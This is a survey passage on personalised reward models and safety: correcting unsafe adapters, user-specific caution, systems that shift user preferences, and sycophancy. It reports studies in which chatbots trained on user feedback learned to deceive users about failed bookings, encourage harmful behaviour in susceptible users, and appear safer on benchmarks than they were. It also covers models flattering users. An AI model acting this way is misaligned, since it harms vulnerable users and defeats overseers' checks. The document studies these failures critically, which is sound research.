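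The only language test was very simple, with an agent choosing between pairs of ready-made answers to a single question. The new method cut the safety cost from 0.24 to zero, but the task reward also fell, from 0.95 to 0.75.

The main weakness is the assumption that everyone shares the rule. When Lin and Brown flipped some preference labels at random, violations increased. Real disagreement, such as PRISM participants' differing views on guardrails, could be worse than random errors because it is consistent. If a group of users like Tom consistently prefers answers that omit warnings, omitting them becomes a behaviour the high-level policy can choose for other users too.

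### Correcting an adapter after training

When a LoRA adapter has weakened a model's safety, CSULoRA ("closest safe update low-rank adaptation") can edit the adapter without further training. It is designed to shrink the parts of the update most likely to have done harm while keeping the update as close as possible to the original.

The method needs two earlier versions of the language model, one from before its developer trained it to be safe and helpful and one from after. Subtracting the first version's weights from the second's shows what that training changed. CSULoRA takes the main directions of this change as a stand-in for safe behaviour. It does so for both the inputs and the outputs of each weight matrix, which divides the adapter's update into four parts:

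- one inside both sets of directions
- two inside only one of them
- one outside both

The first part stays as it is. For each of the others, the method balances closeness to the original update against a penalty on size, and the best solution is to multiply the part by

1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E / (E₁ + 0.05 × E_total)

E is the part's energy (the sum of its squared entries), E₁ is the energy of the part inside both sets, and E_total is the energy of the whole update. For example, suppose 10 percent of the energy is inside both sets, 10 percent is in each of the two mixed parts, and 70 percent is outside both. CSULoRA then multiplies each mixed part by 0.6 and the outside part by about 0.18.

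Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on adapters they had deliberately made unsafe. They fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of which showed the model complying with unsafe requests.

| Model | Stage | Harmful requests not refused | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% |
| | After fine-tuning | 60.6% | 83.0% |
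| | After correction | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| | After fine-tuning | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| | After correction | 1.4% | 85.8% |

The correction restored refusals in both models and kept more than half of the gain in following instructions on Llama and all of it on Gemma. SafeLoRA, an older method that projects selected parts of the update onto the safe directions instead of shrinking them gradually, worked on Gemma (4.0 percent) but not on Llama (62.1 percent). The test counts refusals by searching for typical phrases, so it does not measure how harmful the other answers were.

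These adapters changed what a language model writes, and their unsafe examples were planted, so it is still an open question whether the correction would help a reward model fitted to one person's tastes. CSULoRA would also leave nearly untouched an update that exactly reversed the original safety training. The safe directions have no sign, so such an update would lie almost entirely inside both sets. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the directions as an imperfect proxy and do not claim that the method guarantees safety.

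### Users who need more caution than the population

Personalisation can make a model less careful, but some users need it to make the model more careful. A film that suits most adults may be a bad recommendation for someone with a history of self-harm or a phobia of needles, and a safety rule written for everyone would not exclude it. Shrinkage toward the population can also harm this user, by lowering the unusually high weight their reward model gives to caution.

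*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this problem from Reddit requests for films and games. In one example, a user wants a film for an eight-year-old girl in which a woman fights monsters, and mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but contains firearms, so *Coraline* would be a better choice.

For each conversation about films, a language model infers which of 20 sensitivities the user has. A film's risk for that user combines parental-guide ratings of violence, frightening scenes and three other categories, weighted by their relevance to the sensitivity. A separate database lists specific triggers, such as the death of an animal. If a film contains one of the user's triggers, its risk is set to the maximum regardless of its other ratings, which works like a constraint within the risk score.

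Measured this way, 35.1 percent of the films in GPT-5.2's top five broke the user's constraint. GPT-5.2 had no special training for the task. After SafeCRS training, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was 1.2 percent. The trained Llama model was somewhat worse at finding the films that Reddit users had recommended. Its top ten included 11.1 percent of them, compared with 13.8 percent for GPT-5.2.

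Training first teaches the model to identify and remove unsuitable films. It then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for relevance, safety and the length of the list. The method puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, because correct recommendations are rare and the more frequent safety signal could otherwise outweigh the relevance signal. The total is still a weighted sum, so a film's relevance can in principle make up for breaking a constraint.

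The labels are also imperfect. In an audit of 50 cases, human annotators judged that only 74 percent of the reference films left after filtering respected the user's constraint. In a second, more encouraging audit of 150 cases, human raters found violations in about 0.4 percent of the recommendations from two other models trained in the same way.

### Personal and general safety rules

A model of one user's safety needs therefore has to allow for differences in both directions. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes these differences with two sets of requests: R_G, those that general safety rules allow, and R_U, those that are legitimate for a particular user.

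| | In R_U: legitimate for this user | Outside R_U |
|---|---|---|
| In R_G: general rules allow it | Answer | Refuse because of a personal restriction |
| Outside R_G: general rules forbid it | Answer because of a personal exception | Refuse |

The phobic viewer's restriction belongs in the top right. The bottom left contains requests that general rules forbid but that a user's profession or circumstances make legitimate. In this scheme, the ideal system answers every request in R_U and no others. General rules affect its decision only by influencing how someone defines that set.

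A user's comparisons are reasonable evidence for making R_U smaller, but much weaker evidence for making it larger. If someone keeps rejecting films with guns, the system can stop recommending them, and a mistake means little more than her missing a film she might have enjoyed. Tom's choices show that he dislikes warnings, but not that he can use dangerous information safely. A developer could therefore let an adapter add restrictions freely, but require separate authorisation from someone entitled to give it before the adapter removes a general restriction.

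## How a system can change the preferences it learns

In a personalised system, the user reacts to an answer, the adapter refits to her reactions, and the refitted adapter shapes the next answers. If those answers also change what she wants, the adapter learns preferences that the system helped to create. A developer who treats her comparisons as evidence of her wishes assumes that she had those wishes before the system asked, which may then be false. A single user's feedback can also affect everyone else by altering a model that all users share.

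### Three causes of the same change

Maya, from the earlier example, chose the more cautious answer nine times in ten. Suppose she chooses it only seven times in her next ten comparisons.

This could be chance, since she would still have a 7 percent chance of choosing the cautious answer seven times or fewer if her preferences were unchanged. Her preferences may also have changed, perhaps because she has trained as a nurse and no longer needs the warnings. Or the system may have caused the change by answering bluntly for a month until she stopped missing the warnings.

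Chance can also start an induced change. When the system fits all 20 of Maya's choices together, 16 of them cautious, its estimate of her weight on caution falls from 2.2 to ln(16/4), or about 1.4. The system then shows her fewer warnings and she gets used to that, so her later choices match the lower estimate even though the initial drop was due to chance.

With more comparisons, a developer can eventually tell whether a user's preferences have changed or her choices are just noisy. But the comparisons can't show whether the system caused the change, because her choices change either way. For that, the developer needs to know what she would have wanted without the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines a system as influencing a person's preferences if it alters the probabilities of the paths those preferences could take, compared with a system that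 does nothing.

A developer could estimate the average effect of personalisation by giving some randomly chosen users the population model and comparing them with users who have adapters. This wouldn't identify the individuals who had changed because of personalisation, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without an adapter over the same period. It would also miss any influence that the population model has on everyone.

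Even asking people to compare options can change the preferences that the comparisons are meant to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research which found that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. The effect is most common when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. A new user with no settled view on how cautious the system should be may therefore form one while making the comparisons.

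### A model in which actions change preferences

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds θ, the person's current preferences along with any beliefs or moods that affect how she judges things. The probabilities then take the form

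T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the chance that action a, taken in state s with a person in condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′.

Suppose a service sends a user one news bulletin a day for three days. She wants sober bulletins and rates each of them 1. She rates an alarming bulletin 0, but reading one leaves her anxious for more. From then on she rates alarming bulletins 3 and sober ones 0.

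Three sober bulletins earn 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and three alarming ones earn 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. A system that maximises the ratings she actually gives will therefore send the alarming ones, even though by her original wishes the alarming bulletins are worth 0 and the sober ones are worth 3.

Predicting her ratings more accurately would not settle which total to use. The paper calls such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

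We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad. If the sober bulletins were familiar pop songs and the alarming ones were string quartets, the same numbers would describe someone acquiring a taste she may be glad to have.

### Eight rules for whose wishes count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives that a developer could give such a system. The table applies them to the bulletins, on the assumption that without the service the user would get no bulletins, would rate that outcome 0, and would keep the same wishes.

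| Objective | How it judges a plan | Sober plan | Alarming plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by her wishes at that step | 3 | 6 |
| Final reward | Every step by her wishes at the end | 3 | 9 |
| Initial reward | Every step by her wishes at the start | 3 | 0 |
| Natural shifts | By the wishes she would have had without the system | 3 | 0 |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not alter how her wishes develop | 3 | Forbidden |
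| Myopic | The current step only | 1 on day one | 0 on day one |
| Privileged reward | By one set of wishes that the developer picks | 3 or 0 | 0 or 9 |
| ParetoUD | Must be no worse than inaction by any set of wishes | Allowed | Allowed |

Real-time and final reward both give the system an incentive to change the user's preferences. This incentive is strongest with final reward, because a user who has come to like alarming bulletins also approves of the first one in retrospect.

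The objectives that protect her here fail in other cases. If she already craved alarming bulletins when the system learned her preferences, it would keep sending them under the initial reward objective. If she later lost the craving, that objective could even favour restoring it. Refitting the adapter regularly may not help, since a user whose craving the system has maintained will express the same preference again.

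Optimising a person's initial reward can also change the wishes it serves. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. If the system serves that ambition, he becomes a poet, his wishes change, and he then loses ten points at every step as measured by his new wishes.

Developers can judge a system by the wishes a person would have had without it. This avoids some of the problem of the system changing people's preferences, but it leaves no room for improving those wishes, and people's preferences can also develop badly on their own. Forbidding all influence on preferences rules out much of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. A privileged reward, which treats one set of wishes as the correct one, works if the developer picks the right set, but the original problem was how to pick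 it.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows a plan only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every set of wishes the person could have. It then excludes any plan for which another passing plan scores better under at least one set of wishes and no worse under the rest. In the example, both plans pass because an alarming bulletin is no worse than none under her original wishes. The rule becomes very cautious when the two sets of wishes conflict more sharply. If she would originally have rated an alarming bulletin −3, and would later rate a sober one −3, the only plan that passes is to send nothing.

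The paper concludes that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, so there may be no simple solution. Its evidence is a set of small invented examples. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users.

Developers of personalised reward models choose among these objectives, often without meaning to. Fitting an adapter once and then training a policy against it resembles initial reward. The paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user who, at the time, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Maximising a user's clicks over many sessions resembles real-time reward, and training on ratings people give after reading the answers resembles final reward.

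### Planning further ahead

A system that plans only one day ahead sends the sober bulletin, which earns 1 instead of 0. A system that plans two days ahead chooses the alarming plan, which earns 3 instead of 2. More generally, the paper proves that if a one-way change in preferences raises the best achievable average reward, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

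This suggests keeping the planning horizon short, which also removes any form of influence that takes many steps. But a system with a short horizon can't account for delayed harms. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the service less tomorrow. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A system that uses a personal reward model to choose the best of several answers optimises only the next answer, without planning to change the user. It can still change her as a side effect. And a developer who keeps whichever version of the system gets the best ratings after three months is selecting for effects over those three months, even if each version optimises only the next answer.

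### Training on feedback from users who can be misled

The bulletin example assumes that training would find the more profitable strategy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it does, using simulated users and four kinds of conversation:

- A user describes a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, to a therapy chatbot.
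- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. A copy without the new training simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the conversations about harmful choices. The team trained the chatbot on these ratings using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so doesn't need comparisons between answers. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

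When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. Even when these users made up just 2 percent, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98 percent properly. Encouraging everyone would have lost the majority's approval, so the chatbot got the highest ratings by distinguishing between the two groups. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target susceptible users without those hints.

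Two kinds of safeguard worked poorly. The first was to mix in standard safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised the harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations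 that the filter let through.

The experiment is an early demonstration in simulation and does not measure how real people respond. Williams and colleagues call the conversations about harmful choices unrealistic. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, rather than changing what they wanted over time. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so the results don't test the prediction about longer planning.

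All users also shared one chatbot, which told them apart by cues in the text. Williams and colleagues expect adapters trained for individual users to make the effects worse, but they did not test this. Their expectation seems plausible when a developer trains a whole policy on one susceptible person's approval. The risk should be smaller when an adapter with ten weights only chooses among answers from a model that rarely gives harmful ones.

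### Who moves whom in a conversation

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured opinion change on both sides of conversations between people and GPT-4o. The researchers gave each of 266 US adults a controversial topic, such as whether parents should track children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their view. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, whose instructions were to take the opposite side. For one of these two groups, the instructions also included the participant's demographic details, self-description and opinions.

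| | Average change in the person | Average change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are measured in points on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. Neither chatbot changed people's opinions detectably more than the written statement did. The chatbots' positions moved much further, usually toward the participant's, and the average gap between them fell by about half.

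The finding about people offers limited reassurance. The comparison group also read an argument against their view, so the study does not show that chatbots have no influence. The study is too small to rule out a modest extra effect from the personalised chatbot, which by a rough calculation could have changed opinions by half a point more than the statement did. The ten-minute interaction was very short compared with months of use.

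Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides, but their data support this only weakly. The two groups of people differed by 0.06 points, far too little to distinguish from chance. The chatbots differed by 0.29 points, with a standard error of about 0.17, so chance could explain that too. The chatbots also started close to the opposite end of the scale, which left them little room to move except toward the participant. The paper reports a final sample of 259 people, but the three groups add up to 249.

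Within one session, most of the adjustment came from the chatbot. The loop may begin when the system shifts toward the user's views and then repeats them back to her. Longer studies, with a comparison group that doesn't use the system, are needed to test whether this changes people over months. Kanwal and Tran cite one such study of social media, a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. It shows that a personalised service can affect people's attitudes over time, but it did not involve chatbots or reward models.

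### Counting recent choices more

If a user's wishes change for whatever reason, old comparisons become misleading. Time-weighted learning reduces their influence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the training loss on each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the current time step, t is the step when the person made the choice, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a choice from the previous step has full weight, one made 20 steps earlier has a weight of 0.36, and one made 60 steps earlier has a weight of 0.05.

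If the user makes one comparison per step, the weights in a long record add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the adapter has an effective memory of about 20 comparisons, however many she has made. The discount applies per step, not per comparison, so if she makes five comparisons per step, the adapter has an effective memory of about 100.

A shorter memory follows changes faster but is noisier. The table assumes one comparison per step. Its last column shows the typical error in estimating how often a user picks the cautious answer when the true rate is 70 percent.

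| Discount | Effective memory | New comparisons needed to reduce old ones to 10% of the weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 11 | 15 points |
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 | 7 points |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 | 3 points |

Son and colleagues make the same trade-off in their theory by splitting the error into a learning part, which comes from having too little data, and a tracking part, which comes from using data that are out of date. Their recommended discount is

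γ = 1 − √(B / dT)

B is a limit on how much preferences can change in total, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. The more preferences can change, the shorter the memory should be. When preferences change, the guaranteed bound on lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only four times as much.

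Researchers tested the time-weighted method by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on data with simulated preference changes. In one test, the labels gradually shifted from typical US answers on global issues to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The time-weighted method predicted the final preferences more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for methods that weight all data equally. When most labels switched suddenly and late, the gap reached 20 percentage points. When preferences didn't change, the two approaches did equally well.

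These tests used thousands of comparisons, and the simulated changes affected the whole dataset. One user with a few dozen choices has much less data, so discounting could easily lose more accuracy than it gains.

Discounting also limits how far a user's model can diverge. In the earlier shrinkage example, the population average had the same weight as 20 of the user's own comparisons. With a discount of 0.95 and one comparison per step, the total weight of her comparisons never exceeds 20, however many she makes, so her model moves at most about halfway from the population average to her own estimate.

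Son and colleagues attribute changing preferences to outside causes, such as new information or cultural trends. In that case, a person's latest choices are the best guide to what she wants. But time weighting adapts just as quickly to a change that the system caused. After 45 choices in favour of alarming bulletins, the user's original preference for sober ones would have only 10 percent of the weight. A developer who uses time weighting should therefore keep the old comparisons, since they may be the only record of what the user wanted before.

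### Proposals for limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and should govern that influence. Their approach, constructive alignment, starts from three claims. People have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. All the layers change over time, and people form them partly through interaction, including with technology.

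Their model extends the dynamic-reward process by adding the person's beliefs about the world and separating the system's action from the interaction design, such as how an app frames options or asks for input. This separation helps to show who is responsible for a change. For example, an algorithm picks the news story, but a designer decides to send an alert about it at midnight.

The system then maximises an estimate of the person's well-being within certain limits. One limit, inner coherence, caps the total conflict over time between the layers of her preferences. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied she would be when she looks back on the whole course of events with her final preferences.

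The bulletin example shows a weakness in the second limit. By the third day, the user prefers alarming bulletins and doesn't object to having received them, so the plan passes. Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as final reward, because the system can shape the preferences used to judge it. The change would show up in a test of inner coherence if she still valued calm while craving alarm, but a system that also changed her values would pass. The test might also fail a system that helped her give up smoking, since quitting creates conflict between a craving and a goal.

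Kanwal and Tran also call for bounds on manipulation, and in this example the outcome would depend entirely on them. To set one, a developer would have to know how much the user would have changed without the system's influence. The framework also requires the system to infer her layers of preference from her behaviour, which the system influences. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and a starting point, so a developer could not yet apply it.

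Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, is more pessimistic about whether users can correct the process themselves. Yao uses "drift" to mean that the system's answers come to depend less on the user's current message and more on their shared history. Each answer contains guesses about what the user really wants, which stay in the conversation and influence later guesses. In Yao's invented example, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to write a work report. The assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it, and finally cites her continuing to talk as evidence against her refusal.

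Structural drift is the part that Yao claims would remain even if the user were perfectly rational. Yao supports this with a simulation by other researchers, in which such a user could still come to believe something false. But the simulation doesn't establish that structural drift exists, because a user acquiring a false belief is different from a system that stops responding to her messages. Yao's paper reports no measurements of real conversations, and it assumes that the system picks whatever answer will keep the user talking. That may be true of some products, but it doesn't follow from training a reward model on comparisons of quality.

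Yao also claims that drift can slow but never reverse unless the user clears or leaves the conversation. The argument is that a mistake remains in the context even after the user corrects it. However, the correction remains too, and Yao does not show that the mistake must have more influence.

A user can reverse a preference that a per-user adapter has learned. If Maya first picks the cautious answer nine times in ten and then the bold one nine times in ten, her weight on caution returns to zero. But she can only do this if she sees both kinds of answer, and a system that shows only the answer with the highest personal reward may never show her the bold one.

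A developer can also reset an adapter to the population model at any time, but this does not restore the user's earlier preferences. If she still prefers alarming bulletins, the adapter could relearn that preference from her next few dozen choices.

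## How adapting to a user turns into agreeing with the user

A system can learn to flatter a user without changing what she wants. If she already tends to pick answers that agree with her, a per-user adapter can learn agreement as one of her preferences, just as it learns that she likes short answers. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when a correction or an independent view is warranted. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

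### Learning agreement from someone who is usually right

Suppose a reward model has two features, whether an answer is correct and whether it agrees with the user. The population model gives them weights of 1 and 0. Nadia compares answers to questions in which she states a belief. Her belief happens to be true every time, so in each pair the answer that agrees with her is correct and the one that disagrees is wrong. She picks the agreeing answer nine times in ten, which implies a reward gap of about 2.2.

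The population model's gap is only 1, so the adapter has to account for another 1.2. Agreement and correctness always occur together in her comparisons, so her choices can't show how much of the extra 1.2 belongs to each, and the split depends on the shrinkage rule. If she has made enough comparisons to determine the total, the rule divides the 1.2 in proportion to τ², the variance between users on each feature. For example, if τ² is nine times as large for agreement as for correctness, agreement gets 1.08 and correctness gets 0.12.

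Now Nadia states a false belief. The population model scores a correction 1 point above an answer that agrees with her. Her own model scores it only 1.12 − 1.08 = 0.04 points higher, although none of her choices rewarded agreement with a false belief.

Comparisons in which the user is wrong could separate the two features, but she judges them while she still holds the false belief, so the correction looks like the mistake to her. If she picks the agreeing answer in seven of ten such pairs, her choices imply that this answer should score 0.85 points above the correction.

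Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguish two reasons why people might reward an answer that agrees with a user's belief. They may find a supportive answer more pleasant even when they don't share the belief, or they may share it. Shared belief should matter most when the person who asked the question also judges the answers. If one person in ten believes some myth, a randomly chosen annotator has a 10 percent chance of believing it, but a user who states it in her question already does. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that letting people judge answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic reward models. They have not tested this, but a per-user model built from someone's everyday use would be trained on such judgements.

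### How optimisation amplifies the tilt

Training a policy can turn a small preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. Take a prompt x that contains a false belief, and let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As the first section explained, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr). Shapira and colleagues show that the probability of agreeing then changes by

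Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where both the covariance and the average use the original policy's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. For weak optimisation (a small β), the condition reduces to a comparison of two averages:

E[r(x, y) | A = 1] > E[r(x, y) | A = 0]

In words, answers that agree with the false belief must earn more reward on average than answers that correct it.

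Suppose a user's reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point above every correction, and the original policy agrees 20 percent of the time. The trained policy agrees 40 percent of the time with β = 1 and 97 percent of the time with β = 5. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If the system picks the highest-scoring of eight answers, it shows an agreeing one 83 percent of the time. If the original policy agreed only 1 percent of the time, that figure would be 8 percent.

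Average scores may not predict which answers strong optimisation will favour. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of many answers will almost always pick an agreeing one that scores 5.

These results hold for any reward function, so they apply to one user's model as much as to the population's, but they leave open whether a given model favours agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices correctly, the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. That average can be negative even when agreement wins most pairs. For example, if a user chooses the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out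 of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative. A user who usually likes agreement but firmly rejects it when it is absurd could therefore have a model that favours correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is in shared reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer to each, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored these answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

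They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract λA from the reward on prompts with false beliefs. The smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and corrections, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If agreement always scores 1 point higher, λ is 1. For a user whose model favours agreement by 3 points, λ has to be 3, so a penalty set for the population would be too weak for her. The remedy also needs a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training.

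### Whether people's choices reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. An automated grader rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5 percent of pairs and less in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

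Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. As in Nadia's case, a reward model could learn from those choices to reward agreement rather than correctness. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits the conjecture about self-agreement, because its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. Even where the average gap is small, some users may favour agreement while others dislike it.

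Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers before preference training, each model had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy it would have afterwards. Preference training then raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

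This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which optimisation can increase or decrease agreement depending on the prompt. It gives little reassurance about personalisation, though, because a policy that already agrees with users often will produce many agreeing answers for a personal reward model to select from, and one user's choices may favour agreement much more than the pooled data do.

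### Giving an assistant a profile or a memory

Most research on personalisation and sycophancy gives a language model information about the user in its prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

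Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile based on those conversations. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
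| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Personal context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, although its starting rate of 41 percent was not low. The other models' results are hard to attribute to knowledge of the user. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may have had more effect than the profile's content. Unrelated factual conversations also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. How accurately a model had inferred a student's personality made no significant difference.

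The results differed for political explanations. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Conversation history alone had no significant effect, but when the model could infer a student's views very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to them. A general tendency to please may be enough for a model to agree with a user about her conduct, but it has to know her political views to adopt them.

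Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. It contains 3,298 messages written to get a model to agree with one of 953 invented people, and each message contains a claim labelled in advance for validity. The grader counts an answer as a failure only if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs challenging. The grader matched expert judgements on about 93 percent of held-out cases.

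Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase over the model with no context fell to 2.42 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the user's own profile and the message. Past conversations without a profile added about 2 points, even when they were someone else's.

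Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, report a much larger effect. Their test, PRISK, varies the profile and the retrieved memories separately and scores a model's resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100. Average resistance across 13 models was 87 with no context, 67 with memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. The fall from no context to both, 61.7 points, is nearly nine times SycoDrift's figure.

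The two numbers measure different things. PRISK's judge scores how far an answer drifts toward the user's preferences compared with a general answer, and some of that drift may be what the user wanted. SycoDrift counts only failures to challenge a doubtful claim. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a PRISK profile, 94.8 percent of the answers switched to the opposite side. An answer that changes sides whenever the user does gives her no independent information about the question.

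Memory also allows a kind of sycophancy that doesn't arise when a user asks a single question. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant will agree that it remembers things the user never told it.

### From prompts to per-user reward models

These experiments all change the text that a language model reads, rather than fitting a reward model to a user. They show that models can use information about a person to agree with her. How much this applies to personalised reward models depends on their design.

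The effect should carry over most easily to a reward model whose prompt includes the user's profile or past choices, because such a model is itself a language model with personal context. It could still be weak there, since models given past comparisons in the earlier label-swapping test mostly ignored which answer the user had chosen.

An adapter with a fixed basis takes no user profile as input, so it can become sycophantic only if some combination of its scoring functions tracks agreement. This seems plausible, because Yang and colleagues could make all three of their models more or less sycophantic by steering along a direction in each model's internal activity. An embedding taken from a similar model might contain such a direction, and a user's weights could then favour it. The adapter could detect agreement with a belief stated in the prompt. To match beliefs the user hadn't stated,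 it would need to have learned to score their content highly, for example by favouring a political slant.

The 7-point rise caused by a one-paragraph profile doesn't predict how large an effect ten fitted weights would have. In the most careful tests, adapters fitted to real people's choices between texts have also learned almost nothing about individual tastes, so they may not learn a person's taste for agreement either.

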